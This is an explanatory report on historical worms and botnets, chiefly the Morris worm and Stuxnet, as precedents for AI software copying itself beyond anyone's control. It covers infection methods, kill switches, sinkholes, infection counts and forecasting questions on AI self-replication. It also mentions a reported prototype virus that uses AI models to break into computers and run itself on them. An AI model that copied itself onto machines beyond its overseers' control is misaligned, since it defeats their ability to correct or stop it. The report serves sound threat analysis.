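# Computer worms and botnets as precedents for software beyond its creators' control

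## What does it mean to lose control of a worm or botnet?

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, over a network or on removable drives such as USB sticks. A botnet is a set of infected computers that receive commands from an operator, usually without their owners' knowledge. Worms and botnets are the main historical cases of software that spread further than its authors intended or could undo. People who ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system might one day copy itself beyond anyone's control often cite them as precedents. The comparison depends on what "out of control" means, because the phrase covers at least four situations, and an outbreak can be in one without being in the others.

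### How a worm spreads

Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, traces the word "worm" to John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which programs called tapeworms live inside computers and spread to other machines. Researchers at Xerox PARC borrowed the name for programs that moved around a network doing useful work, and described them in 1982. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who helped fight the 1988 outbreak, defined a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program runs. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, kept the distinction but conceded that the line is "not all that sharp".

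A worm finds another machine, gets in, copies itself and starts the copy, which then does the same. Spafford reconstructed in detail how the Morris worm of 1988, named after its author Robert T. Morris, followed this cycle. Each running copy collected the names and addresses of other computers from the files of the machine it was on. It then tried to get into them through a flaw in the mail program, a flaw in a utility for looking up users, logins that some machines accepted from each other without a password, and guessed passwords. Once in, it sent over a starter program of 99 lines, which the new machine compiled and ran. The starter connected back to the machine it had come from, fetched the main program and launched it.

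Later worms vary these steps. Some try internet addresses at random, which specialists call scanning. Others work from a list that the attacker prepared in advance, or wait for victims to make contact. Morris's program used local information because, as Weaver and colleagues explain, the internet of 1988 was so sparse that random guesses would mostly have missed. Scanning produces traffic quite unlike normal use, so defenders can detect it, but a worm that contacts only machines its host already deals with may look locally like normal traffic. Worms also differ in how a copy starts. An email worm may sit idle until somebody opens an attachment, whereas a worm that exploits an always-on service can run at once.

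A worm can spread without any further message from its author. Its payload is everything it carries apart from the code for spreading, including any code for remote control or updating. Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common case was a worm with no payload, or with one that did not work. An author who wants to direct a worm after release has to build in a way to do so, and a bug in that code does not stop the worm from spreading.

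### What a botnet adds

Operators usually control infected machines through a command server, a computer or internet domain that the machines contact at intervals to download instructions or new code. The operator can then have thousands of machines send spam, or flood a website with traffic until it fails (a denial-of-service attack), and can change the program long after its release. Defenders can attack the server, since machines that cannot reach it receive no orders. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 of the people who fought the Conficker worm, reports that botnet programs used to carry a few dozen fixed domains, which defenders learned to block. Conficker's author responded with a program that computed a new list of domains every day.

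"Worm" describes how a program spreads, while "botnet" describes a group of infected machines that someone can control remotely. The two can overlap, as with Conficker, a worm that built a botnet. Slammer, a 2003 worm, had no payload and built no botnet. An operator can also build a botnet without a worm, for instance by emailing a malicious attachment to many people.

### Author control, defender control and four situations

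There are two kinds of control over a worm or botnet, and either can be lost while the other remains. Author control is the ability of the people who wrote or released the program to direct, stop or recall its copies. Defender control is the ability of anyone else, such as machine owners, security firms or the police, to stop the copies or make them harmless.

A program may spread further than its author intended. Weaver and colleagues, for example, call the Morris worm "an experiment which escaped". In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) give the example of NotPetya, a data-destroying worm that Russia used against Ukraine in 2017 but that also harmed companies in Russia. The report adds that Conficker spread so widely that the criminal group behind it found it "too hot to use".

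This test is hard to apply because it requires knowing what the author intended. Halstead and Righetti rely on a 2019 newspaper article for their account of Conficker, while The Rendon Group, writing much closer to the events, considered the author's intent unclear. Halstead and Righetti list 17 major worm attacks and could suggest no motive for five of them. They also distinguish harm that an attacker foresaw from harm that the attacker did not. An author who releases a worm expecting collateral damage has been reckless but has not lost control.

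An author may also be unable to recall a program. Morris's worm had no way to receive instructions. It contained code to send a one-byte report to a computer at Berkeley, but Spafford found that the code was faulty and that no report ever left. In the early hours of the outbreak, Morris telephoned an acquaintance at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with three brief steps for stopping the worm, but overloaded machines and networks delayed the message for well over 24 hours. Even if it had arrived on time, the machines' owners would have had to carry out the steps themselves. Meanwhile, programmers at Berkeley and Purdue worked out and published their own remedies, most of them within about a day, which gave defenders a good deal of control over the copies while Morris still had none.

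Conficker is nearly the reverse case, because defenders limited its author's control but could not remove the program. An alliance of companies and researchers blocked the domains that infected machines would have contacted for orders. Its members told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from commanding the botnet, though the author still managed to push an update to part of it. They said their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Microsoft had issued a patch before the worm appeared, but the worm spread among computers whose owners had not installed it. Defenders had a remedy but no power to apply it to other people's computers. Some members doubted that complete removal had ever been realistic.

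Finally, a botnet may no longer have anyone in command. PlugX is a remote-access program, and SecurityWeek reports that a China-linked group released a version in 2020 that spreads by itself on USB drives. All copies of this version reported to a single internet address. Aimé and Meslay (2024) recount in *Unplugging PlugX* that they took ownership of that address in September 2023 and turned it into a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that infected machines connect to instead of the command server. Within weeks, it received requests from hundreds of thousands of addresses. Aimé and Meslay write that the botnet can be considered "dead", while SecurityWeek describes it as still active but outside its operators' control. Both descriptions fit the facts, so a forecasting question about whether the botnet is "active" could be resolved either way.

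People other than its creator may still be able to control an abandoned botnet. Aimé and Meslay warn that anyone who controls the server, or can intercept traffic to it, can send arbitrary commands to the infected machines. Defenders could in principle use the same channel to make the program delete itself, but this raises legal questions about altering strangers' computers. An earlier worm, Code Red II, left a back door that let anyone with a web browser run commands on an infected machine. Weaver and colleagues record that some people used it to turn off the vulnerable web server and restart the computer.

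### Why size is a poor sign

Even a very large botnet is usually best understood as a tool under its operator's control. Spam and denial-of-service attacks require machines that respond to orders, so operators have good reason to keep control of them. This is an inference from what botnets are for, not from a count of how many still respond to their operators. It agrees with how security researchers have long described the danger, which is that attackers will have too much control. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) warns of attackers who "rapidly gain control of vast numbers of Internet hosts".

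Mirai, a botnet of 2016, consisted mainly of small internet-connected devices. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) describes how it overwhelmed several high-profile targets, which somebody had chosen and ordered it to attack. The paper also reports that variants (changed versions of the program) competed for the same vulnerable devices, which suggests that rival operators each commanded a share. By contrast, Slammer's author could not direct any copy of the worm once it was released, even though it infected far fewer machines than Conficker.

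An infection count estimates how far a program has spread, and the estimate depends on the counting method. It does not measure whether the program's author can still direct it. Evidence about that has to come from the program's code or from what happens to its command server.

### What a forecasting question needs

People answer a forecasting question by giving the probability of a future event, and someone later resolves it by deciding, under rules written in advance, whether the event happened. The rules have to specify an event that outsiders can observe, a threshold (the number or condition that must be reached for the answer to be yes), a source for the evidence, and a date by which the event must have happened. *AI Warning Signs*, a prediction-market question, has all of these. It resolves yes if, according to "credible sources", an AI system built on a large language model or similar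 model replicates itself onto 50 or more devices before 1 January 2030. The source is the least precise part, since "credible" leaves open who must report the event and what they must have measured. Another question, *When will an AI first replicate onto new hardware against user intent?*, has no numerical threshold or named source and resolves on the first evidence that its writer finds "compelling (to me)", so two careful people could resolve it differently.

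These forecasting questions are openly modelled on malware (malicious software). *AI Warning Signs* follows a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks whether an AI system will copy itself across the internet "like a computer virus" by the end of 2029. To resolve yes, Manifold's *Will AI spread through malware before 2025?* required a chain of three computers, with AI software on each one breaking into the next against its owner's will. It resolved no. Malware is an obvious precedent because it is the one field in which programs have been copying themselves onto strangers' machines for decades while other people kept records. Halstead and Righetti list attacks from 1999 to 2017 and give an estimated number of infected systems for all but one. The record for AI systems is much shorter. In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) reported a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into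 computers and then runs those models on the computers it has captured.

The borrowed terms remain ambiguous. *AI Warning Signs* requires that replication not rely on continued human control, but it counts deliberate releases as well as accidents, so it tests one aspect of author control and ignores the author's intent. It also ignores defender control, so a program that owners wiped from their machines in an afternoon would count just as much as one that lasted for years. The Manifold question required an intrusion against the owner's will but did not require that the author had lost control, so an operator could have supervised the whole chain. These differences matter to forecasters because, as Halstead and Righetti observe, forecasts can be highly sensitive to a question's exact wording. They revised their own survey questions twice after seeing how test respondents had read them.

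The five outbreaks below are the main test cases. They include two worms not yet mentioned: Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded payment. A kill switch is a condition in a program, intentional or not, that stops the program's copies when it is met.

| Case | Date | Way of spreading | What it is used to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | November 1988 | Flaws in Unix network programs, guessed passwords, trusted logins | Whether an author can stop a program after release |
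| Conficker | November 2008 | A flaw in Windows; later also USB drives | Whether cutting off the author also ends the infection |
| Stuxnet | Discovered in 2010 | USB drives and local networks | Whether infections outside the target amount to an escape |
| Mirai | Late 2016 | Scanning for devices with factory-set passwords | What one can still count once other people have the source code |
| WannaCry | May 2017 | A flaw in Windows file sharing, with no action by the user | Whether a kill switch that a stranger triggers shows lost control |

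## How did the Morris worm get away from its author?

Robert T. Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, wanted his worm to spread widely without attracting attention. It spread widely, but it also filled the machines it reached with copies of itself, and administrators noticed it within hours. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses he had discovered in network security. He intended the worm to take up little computing time and to avoid machines that already had a copy.

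### The night of 2 November 1988

Morris started work on the program in October. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) reports that Cornell's mail logs contain tests of one of the program's attacks from 19 October onwards. Eichin and Rochlis were on a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that took the program apart. The same logs show the worm running at about 5:02 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November, possibly as a final test, and reaching a second Cornell machine two minutes later. The court found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin, and Spafford lists an infection on a public-access machine there at about 6 p.m. The worm reached Stanford by 9 p.m. and Berkeley soon after 10. By midnight it was also at Princeton, the universities of Maryland, Minnesota and Utah, and an army research laboratory.

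The worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using Berkeley-derived versions of the Unix operating system. The flaw it exploited in the mail program, sendmail, was a debugging mode that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Many vendors and administrators left this mode switched on. The worm sent a message whose "recipient" was a command to run the message's text as a program.

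Finger, the user-lookup utility, set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but did not check the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the extra bytes overwrote the address of the next instruction, so the machine ran code contained in the request. This attack worked only on the VAX.

The worm also guessed passwords. Unix kept scrambled passwords in a file that any user could read, so the worm could scramble its guesses and compare the results without causing any failed logins. It tried account names, users' real names, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that the guesses quickly broke more than half of their passwords. When a guess worked, the worm tried that password on the same person's accounts on other machines. It also read the files in which each machine listed the others it trusted, to find logins that needed no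 password.

### Why the copies piled up

Infecting the same machine repeatedly would slow it down and reveal the worm, so Morris included a check. A new copy looked for another copy by trying to connect to a fixed port, a numbered channel through which programs on a machine can communicate. If it found one, the two copies chose a loser at random, and the loser was supposed to exit.

Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their computers answer falsely that they already had a copy. According to the court, he therefore programmed it to duplicate itself every seventh time it received a "yes". Spafford, working from the code, describes a slightly different rule, in which one copy in seven, chosen at random, never checked for other copies and so never shut down because of them. By either account, about one in seven of the copies that arrived at an infected machine stayed.

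If one in seven arriving copies is permanent and the check works perfectly on the rest, leaving one, seven arrivals leave two copies and 70 leave about 11. Spafford records that one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If all of them had succeeded, the rule would have left about 32 permanent copies.

Morris relied on restarts to clear these copies away. Shutting down a computer killed the worm, and the court notes that computers were typically shut down every week or two. The number of permanent copies would grow if each made, on average, more than seven successful attacks on already infected machines before a restart killed it. Spafford found that a copy cleared its list of infected machines after 12 hours and could then attack them again. In a week, it could therefore attack one vulnerable neighbour about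 14 times and leave two new permanent copies. With ten such neighbours, it could make 140 attacks and leave 20. Even if only one in seventy of those attacks had left a permanent copy, there would have been two new ones, so the number would still have grown. These figures assume that every attack succeeds, but they suggest that Morris's ratio was far from safe.

The worm's check for other copies on the same machine was also faulty. Eichin and Rochlis found that copies arriving within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other could fail to complete the check and keep running. On a slow machine, the exchange between two copies could time out. Overload therefore made the check fail more often, which let more copies stay and increased the overload. Even a copy that lost the check collected its lists of targets, tried the obvious passwords and tested ten dictionary words against every account before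 it exited.

Spafford considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload. Nobody measured how many surplus copies came from the rule and how many from the faulty check, so blaming a single badly chosen number may be too simple. Early accounts also disagreed on the number. According to an MIT draft in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), the check ran only one time in fifteen, a figure that Eichin and Rochlis later dropped.

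The worm severely overloaded the machines. Administrators track load with the load average, which indicates how many processes are waiting to run. On a gateway machine (one that connects networks), it was usually below 10 outside working hours. At the University of Utah it rose to 100 within about an hour of infection, and Princeton's main computer crashed after its load average reached 68.

### The message that came too late

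Because the worm could not receive instructions, Morris could only ask other people to stop it. He telephoned Andy Sudduth, an acquaintance at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists at 3:34 on Thursday morning. Its three steps were to repair or disable finger, make sure that sendmail had no debugging mode, and disable a service that ran commands for remote users who supplied a password.

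The message contained valuable information. Eichin and Rochlis believed that only the worm's author could have known the details of the finger flaw at that hour. A Berkeley programmer worked them out at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his email for more than 12 hours, and MIT did not notice the finger attack until about 6 p.m. Prompt delivery of the message might have saved defenders much of a day, but its three steps would not have stopped the worm from spreading through trusted logins.

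Published accounts differ on how late the message was. Eichin and Rochlis write that it spent 20 hours at one mail relay and took another six to reach MIT, and the National Computer Security Center also gives 26 hours. But the message's header, which Eichin and Rochlis reprint, shows that it reached MIT about 50 hours after Sudduth posted it. The relay received the message at 3:47 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday, and the mailing list's host received it nearly 47 hours later, at 11:23 p.m. Pacific time on Friday. It arrived at MIT at 5:59 a.m. on Saturday, the day the *New York Times* named Morris. The 26-hour figure probably comes from comparing the clock times and missing a day. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), based partly on interviews with people who fought the worm, also puts the delay at about two days.

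The court blamed a clogged network for the delay. Eichin and Rochlis thought the relay had probably been out of service for most of the crisis, and eWeek reports that an administrator had shut down a gateway to limit the worm's progress. The message's header supports a shutdown, since nearly all of the delay came after the message reached that one relay. If so, an attempt to contain the worm delayed its author's instructions for stopping it.

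Before releasing the worm, Morris had also made it harder to stop. If every copy had reliably checked for another, administrators could have run a small program that imitated an existing copy, and new copies would have exited. Morris added the one-in-seven rule to defeat this defence. The rule also left Morris without a simple remedy to pass on to others.

### What the court decided about intent

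Prosecutors charged Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. The court put the cost of dealing with the worm at from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris argued that the government had to prove he had intended the damage as well as the access.

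The Second Circuit held that intentional, unauthorised access was enough to convict Morris, whether or not he meant to cause damage. The 1984 version of the law had required a guilty state of mind for both the access and the damage, but in 1986 Congress kept that requirement only for the access. Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded his authority, because he was a legitimate user of several computers on the network. The court rejected this too, since he had used flaws in programs to enter other computers and had designed the worm to guess passwords on machines where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

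The ruling is therefore weaker evidence about loss of control than it may appear. According to its summary of the facts, Morris underestimated how often the worm would reach machines it had already infected, and it copied itself far more than he had anticipated. But the conviction did not depend on this and could have stood even if he had intended every crash. Spafford, writing before any verdict, warned against inferring a motive from the program's behaviour, though he thought it unlikely that someone had started the worm by accident or had intended it not to spread widely.

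The court and Spafford both treat the worm's wide spread as deliberate. According to the court, Morris did not expect so many copies on each machine or the disruption they caused. A test based only on whether a program reached more machines than its author intended could therefore miss the Morris worm.

### Where the figure of 6,000 comes from

The best-known figure for the Morris worm, 6,000 infected computers, came from the press. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, says only that the worm "reportedly infected up to 6,000". It explains that no official estimate existed, partly because no organisation was responsible for collecting the information.

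Eichin and Rochlis describe how the press arrived at the figure of 6,000 infected machines. On Thursday evening, a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller. They said that the internet had 60,000 hosts (connected computers) and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000, or about 200. The host count came from a talk that Mark Lottor had given to network engineers that October. The 10 percent was, according to Eichin and Rochlis, "a pure guess". The press applied it to all 60,000 hosts to get 6,000. Some reporters explained this derivation, but others wrote only that the worm had hit "at least 6,000" machines.

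Infection rates varied so much between sites that even an exact count at MIT would not have justified the extrapolation. At SRI, a research institute, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected. The University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts in 12 hours, but none of the machines attacked was susceptible. The army laboratory reported attacks on only one or two hosts.

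Other estimates are mostly lower. A Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the network told GAO that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. The researcher may have been Clifford Stoll of Harvard's Center for Astrophysics, whose running totals appear in the National Computer Security Center's chronology. He reported more than 15 infected hosts on the ARPANET, one of the internet's main networks, at 1 a.m. on Thursday, and about 1,000 at 4 a.m. The chronology gives no method for either count. Denning (1989), in *The internet worm*, wrote of "several thousand" machines.

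Spafford at first estimated that the worm had infected less than 5 percent of the machines on the internet, which would be under 3,000. In 2003, his paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000, based on "some estimates". By then eWeek had stated as fact that the worm infected 10 percent of the internet.

The evidence best supports an estimate of about 1,000 to a few thousand infected machines. It does not rule out 6,000, but that figure came from multiplying a guessed infection rate by a round number of machines, and later sources that repeat it add no evidence.

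### How defenders removed it

By 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than 12 hours after the first infections, programmers at Berkeley had worked out their first countermeasures, a patch for sendmail and the advice to rename the compiler, which the worm needed to build itself on a new machine. The patch alone was not enough. Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory installed a fix on one VAX, reconnected it to the network and saw the worm return. At MIT's Statistics Center, infected machines kept reinfecting their neighbours while people tried to clean them.

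Better remedies followed that evening. Purdue published a method that needed no new software. An administrator could stop the worm from installing itself by creating a directory with the name that the worm used for its own file. Berkeley released patches for the remaining software flaws, though network trouble delayed some of them until Friday. GAO reports that the worm was gone from most sites by Friday evening, about two days after its release. Some organisations recovered sooner. Metzger (1998), in a message to a security mailing list, recalled that the telecommunications research company Bellcore shut down most of its network on Thursday morning and had most of it running again that evening.

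A few copies lasted much longer. The army laboratory deliberately exposed a specially protected machine and caught a live copy early on Saturday. Network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December. More than three weeks after the outbreak, some sites had still not reconnected because of doubts about the internet's security.

Several things made the worm easy to remove. It altered no existing files, so a restart cleared it from a machine, and patches and other measures kept it from coming back. The specialists who fought it knew one another, and many had the source code of the affected programs. Owners also had a strong reason to act, since an overloaded machine was useless.

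Morris lost control of the worm as soon as he released it, and defenders regained control of most sites within two days. His flawed reinfection check contributed to both outcomes. Eichin and Rochlis considered its flaws critical to the worm's eventual failure, because the overloaded computers led people to notice the worm and fight back. Computer experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have remained undetected for weeks.

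## Did Stuxnet escape from its target?

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, although its creators designed it to damage one kind of industrial plant. Hardly anyone disputes that it spread well beyond the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, in Iran. According to one account, it escaped from the plant. According to another, its creators planted it at five outside organisations, and it spread from there both towards Natanz and away from it. Unlike Morris, they also set a date for the worm to stop spreading, so it is less clear that they lost control of it.

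### Its purpose and its limits

The fullest analysis of Stuxnet is a dossier that Symantec, a US security firm, revised in February 2011. Stuxnet attacked programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery. Engineers often program these using Siemens software called Step 7, on Windows computers that have no internet connection. The worm therefore had to carry its whole payload and reach those computers on USB drives, over local networks or inside Step 7 project files.

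The payload acted only if the controller was a certain Siemens model linked to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) made by a Finnish company or one in Tehran. The worm then waited until the converters had run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for long enough, which took at least about 13 days, before it changed their speed and hid the changes from the plant's operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, described one attack sequence in a report partly reprinted in a legal case study (D'Ascanio, 2015). The worm drove the centrifuges towards 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, and then slowed them towards 2 hertz for 50 minutes.

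Three rules limited Stuxnet's spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB drive after the drive had infected three computers. An infected computer copied the worm to new drives for only 21 days after it was infected. The worm would not install itself on any new computer after 24 June 2012.

The first two rules allowed more spread than they seem to. The cap of three applied to each drive, not each computer, so a computer that had ten drives plugged into it over three weeks could pass the worm to 30 others, each of which would apparently start its own 21 days. Only the final date applied to every route, because the first two rules did not limit the worm on local networks, where it spread through shared folders, a fixed database password and two Windows flaws, one of which Conficker also exploited.

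The expiry date did not remove existing copies. SecurityWeek reports that Kleissner & Associates, a Czech security firm, acquired two of the worm's command domains and saw at least 153 infected machines in 2013 and 2014, nearly half of them in Iran. Six had ties to industrial control systems, according to The Register's *Super Stuxnet's SCADA slaves* (2015). The worm had clearly dwindled by then, though this may be as much because owners cleaned or replaced their machines as because of the expiry date.

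### The quieter version

An earlier version of Stuxnet shows that its creators knew how to build a worm that spread much less. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues describe this version in *Stuxnet 0.5*, using a copy that somebody submitted to a public malware scanner in November 2007. It exploited no flaws in Windows. It infected Step 7 project files on a computer and on any USB drive plugged into it, and spread to another computer only when somebody opened an infected file there. It attacked the centrifuges by closing valves instead of changing their speed.

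| Version | Earliest date known | Ways of spreading | Last date for new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | November 2007 | Step 7 project files | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | 22 June 2009 | Project files, USB drives, local networks | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.100 | 1 March 2010 | As before, but the worm ran as soon as a user viewed an infected drive's contents | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.101 | 14 April 2010 | As in 1.100 | 24 June 2012 |

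Stuxnet's developers finished version 1.001 just 12 days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading. The timing suggests a planned replacement, and the new version had five more ways of reaching a computer. McDonald and colleagues infer that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its purpose. If so, the developers accepted wider spread in return for a better chance of reaching the target. But nobody knows how far version 0.5 spread, and researchers have never recovered some other versions.

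Version 0.5 also shows that the authors relied little on directing their copies. It could download new code but offered no finer control, because it had to work on networks without internet access. It stopped contacting its command servers on 11 January 2009, nearly six months before it stopped spreading, so during those months the authors could not reach the remaining copies over the internet.

### How far it spread

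On 20 July 2010, Symantec began monitoring traffic to the two command domains used by later versions of Stuxnet. iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected* explains that the firm had permission to redirect both domains to a sinkhole at its centre in Dublin. Infected machines that could reach the internet sent their names, their internal and external IP addresses, and whether they ran the Siemens software.

By 29 September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, connecting from more than 40,000 external addresses in over 155 countries. About 60 percent of the machines were in Iran.

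These figures leave out machines without an internet connection, which the worm's creators most wanted to reach. New infections in Iran also stopped appearing in the data on 22 August. Symantec thought that Iran had most likely blocked connections to the command servers and that the worm was still spreading there. The Iranian figure is therefore probably too low.

### The account of an escape from Natanz

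The account of Stuxnet's escape comes from Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), a *New York Times* article that attributed the worm to the United States and Israel. According to Sanger, the worm was meant to stay on the machines at Natanz. In the summer of 2010, shortly after the attackers had sent in a new variant, officials told President Obama that an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer. When the engineer left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect the change and kept copying itself. In an interview for WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues had first assumed that officials released the worm on the internet to get it into Natanz.

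Sanger drew on 18 months of interviews with outside experts and with current and former officials involved in the programme, none of whom agreed to be named. The officials could know things that no outside analyst could, but they were unsure about the error. One of Obama's briefers said they thought the Israelis had modified the code and did not know whether Americans had taken part. emptywheel's *StuxNet* criticised Sanger for later saying that he did not know who made the error, since his article had quoted people blaming Israel. This objection is weak because the article had also called the matter unclear.

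The timing is a more serious problem for Sanger's account. He writes that, within a week of Obama's decision to continue the attacks, another version of the worm brought down just under 1,000 centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. If these were the same machines, they failed months before anyone discovered Stuxnet, and Sanger's sources had the order of events wrong.

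Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, praised Sanger's article overall but thought its account of the worm escaping from Natanz made little sense. He suspected that one of Sanger's sources wanted to blame someone else for an unforeseen side effect of the worm's design.

### The account in the infection log

The rival account relies on a log that the worm kept. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the time, the computer's name and its network domain to a list that later copies carried with them. Anyone with a copy could read the chain of machines it had come through. According to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*, Symantec's researchers noticed the time stamps in November 2010 but had too few samples of the worm to learn much from them. Other antivirus firms then sent Symantec their samples.

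By February 2011, Symantec had 3,280 samples of Stuxnet, whose logs recorded about 12,000 infections. All of these infections traced back to ten initial ones at five organisations between June 2009 and May 2010. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified the five organisations using more than 2,000 files that the Russian security firm had collected. Four were Iranian companies working in industrial automation. The fifth was most probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges.

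Such organisations could have given the worm a way into an isolated plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* had already suggested in December 2010 that Natanz staff might have unknowingly carried the worm in from infected personal computers.

The largest branch began on 23 March 2010 at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. A month later it reached a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and by July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The March variant accounted for 69 percent of the infections in Symantec's logs. Stuxnet could have followed the route Kaspersky describes without any copy leaving Natanz. Grooten (2014) reports in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* that Liam O'Murchu, who co-wrote the Symantec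 dossier, concluded that all the infections had begun outside the plant. Kim Zetter's book *Countdown to Zero Day* gives the same account, which Goodin, writing for Ars Technica, noted contradicted Sanger's.

The log is incomplete, however. The 12,000 infections are about 12 percent of Symantec's count, and they come from the copies that happened to reach antivirus firms. Dark Reading wrote that all 100,000 infections could be traced to the ten machines, but the samples can't support that claim. Symantec warned that the small share of samples recovered might have skewed its comparison of variants.

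### Where both accounts can be true

A copy of the worm whose log begins outside Natanz could still have passed through the plant. For example, it could have started at an automation company, entered Natanz on a USB drive and left on an engineer's laptop. Such a copy may have existed without ever reaching an antivirus firm.

Some objections to Sanger's account concern only its details. *Another Stuxnet Post* (Schneier, 2012) quotes Larry Constantine, who had helped design Siemens programming tools. Constantine pointed out that the controllers held only the sabotage code, so they could not have infected the engineer's computer. He added that the worm spread over local networks and removable media and could not spread across the internet. But the engineer could have picked it up from another Windows computer or a project file, then passed it on at the next office he visited. Constantine also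 claimed that the worm "never was widespread", which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infections.

The officials may also have been describing a real modification. The March 2010 variant was the first to run as soon as a user viewed an infected drive, and it spread the most. That change was deliberate, but officials who learned of its consequences might have described it as an error. This is a guess, and the April variant is some evidence against it, because it was almost identical but caused fewer infections. Where each variant was released may have affected its spread as much as its code did.

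The accounts conflict over what started the worldwide outbreak, and the log is the better evidence on that point. Two firms read it in separately collected files, and the largest branch of infections leads from Behpajooh to other countries, which can explain the outbreak without the engineer's laptop. Sanger's version depends on anonymous officials who were unsure what had happened.

### Did the authors lose control?

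The outbreak's starting point does not show whether Stuxnet's creators lost control of the worm. If they released it outside Natanz, they must have expected it to infect some computers that were not targets. Symantec's dossier calls the extra infections unintentional side effects in one passage, but says in another that the attackers may have considered them necessary. Kaspersky writes that the attackers "lost control of the worm" because of errors or design flaws. The attackers' replacement of version 0.5 suggests that they knowingly took a risk, but not that they foresaw 100,000 infections.

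Sanger's description of the White House meeting is the best evidence that the officials behind Stuxnet did not foresee its spread. Obama asked whether to shut the operation down and whether the code could do damage outside the plant, and he received hedged answers. Even if the officials were wrong about how the worm got out, they would have known whether its spread had surprised them.

Stuxnet's creators had a possible means of recall, which Morris had lacked. Stuxnet could download and run any program from its command servers, and it contained a routine for uninstalling itself. Copies on the same local network also compared versions and installed the newer one, so an update could reach machines without internet access. In principle, the creators could have made many copies delete themselves. Symantec detected no programs sent through this channel, and it closed when the domains were redirected.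 After that, the expiry date was the main control the creators still had over copies outside their target.

Their limits on damage seem to have worked better than their limits on spread. In September 2010, Krebs (2010) relayed a statement from Siemens that the worm had infected control systems in at least 14 working plants without causing a malfunction. The payload was still not harmless, because until defenders redirected the domains, the worm's creators could have run any code they liked on every infected machine that was online.

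Defenders did not have full control either. In March 2011, Symantec officials said the worm was still spreading to more countries and was not under control, according to MEED's *Stuxnet worm still active* (2011). The worm's expiry date was 15 months away.

On this evidence, Stuxnet's creators lost control of where the worm went, and its spread also ended their secrecy. But they kept much of their control over what it damaged. Whether Stuxnet escaped depends on whether escape is defined to require harm.

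### What an outsider could have known in 2010

VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported Stuxnet on 17 June 2010. By the end of September, Symantec had counted the infections and published a detailed analysis. Any analyst could find the worm's expiry date in its code.

The target was harder to establish. On 22 September, Schneier's *The Stuxnet Worm* (2010) quoted a news report that described the target as "still unknown" and speculated that it was the Bushehr nuclear power station. Schneier saw little evidence for this. His October essay, *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* (2010), traced the idea to Langner, who had called it "highly speculative". Schneier also doubted that Iran had the most infections of any country, although Symantec's data put well over half of them there.

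The creators' intentions were harder to establish than the number of infections. In late 2010, someone asked whether a worm had infected 50,000 computers could have answered yes from a single published count. To say whether it had spread further than its creators intended, they would have had to infer the answer from its design, because the infection log became useful only in February 2011 and Sanger's officials did not speak publicly until June 2012. The Institute for Science and International Security made that inference in December 2010 and judged that the spread appeared unintentional. From June 2012, someone could have cited Sanger's article to answer yes, but the infection log does not support the article's account of an escape.

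## How are infected machines counted?

Symantec could count Stuxnet's victims by the names of their computers, but many programs send no identifier. Investigators then have to count internet addresses, which can make the total much too low or several times too high. Each way of collecting addresses also misses different machines.

### Network telescopes

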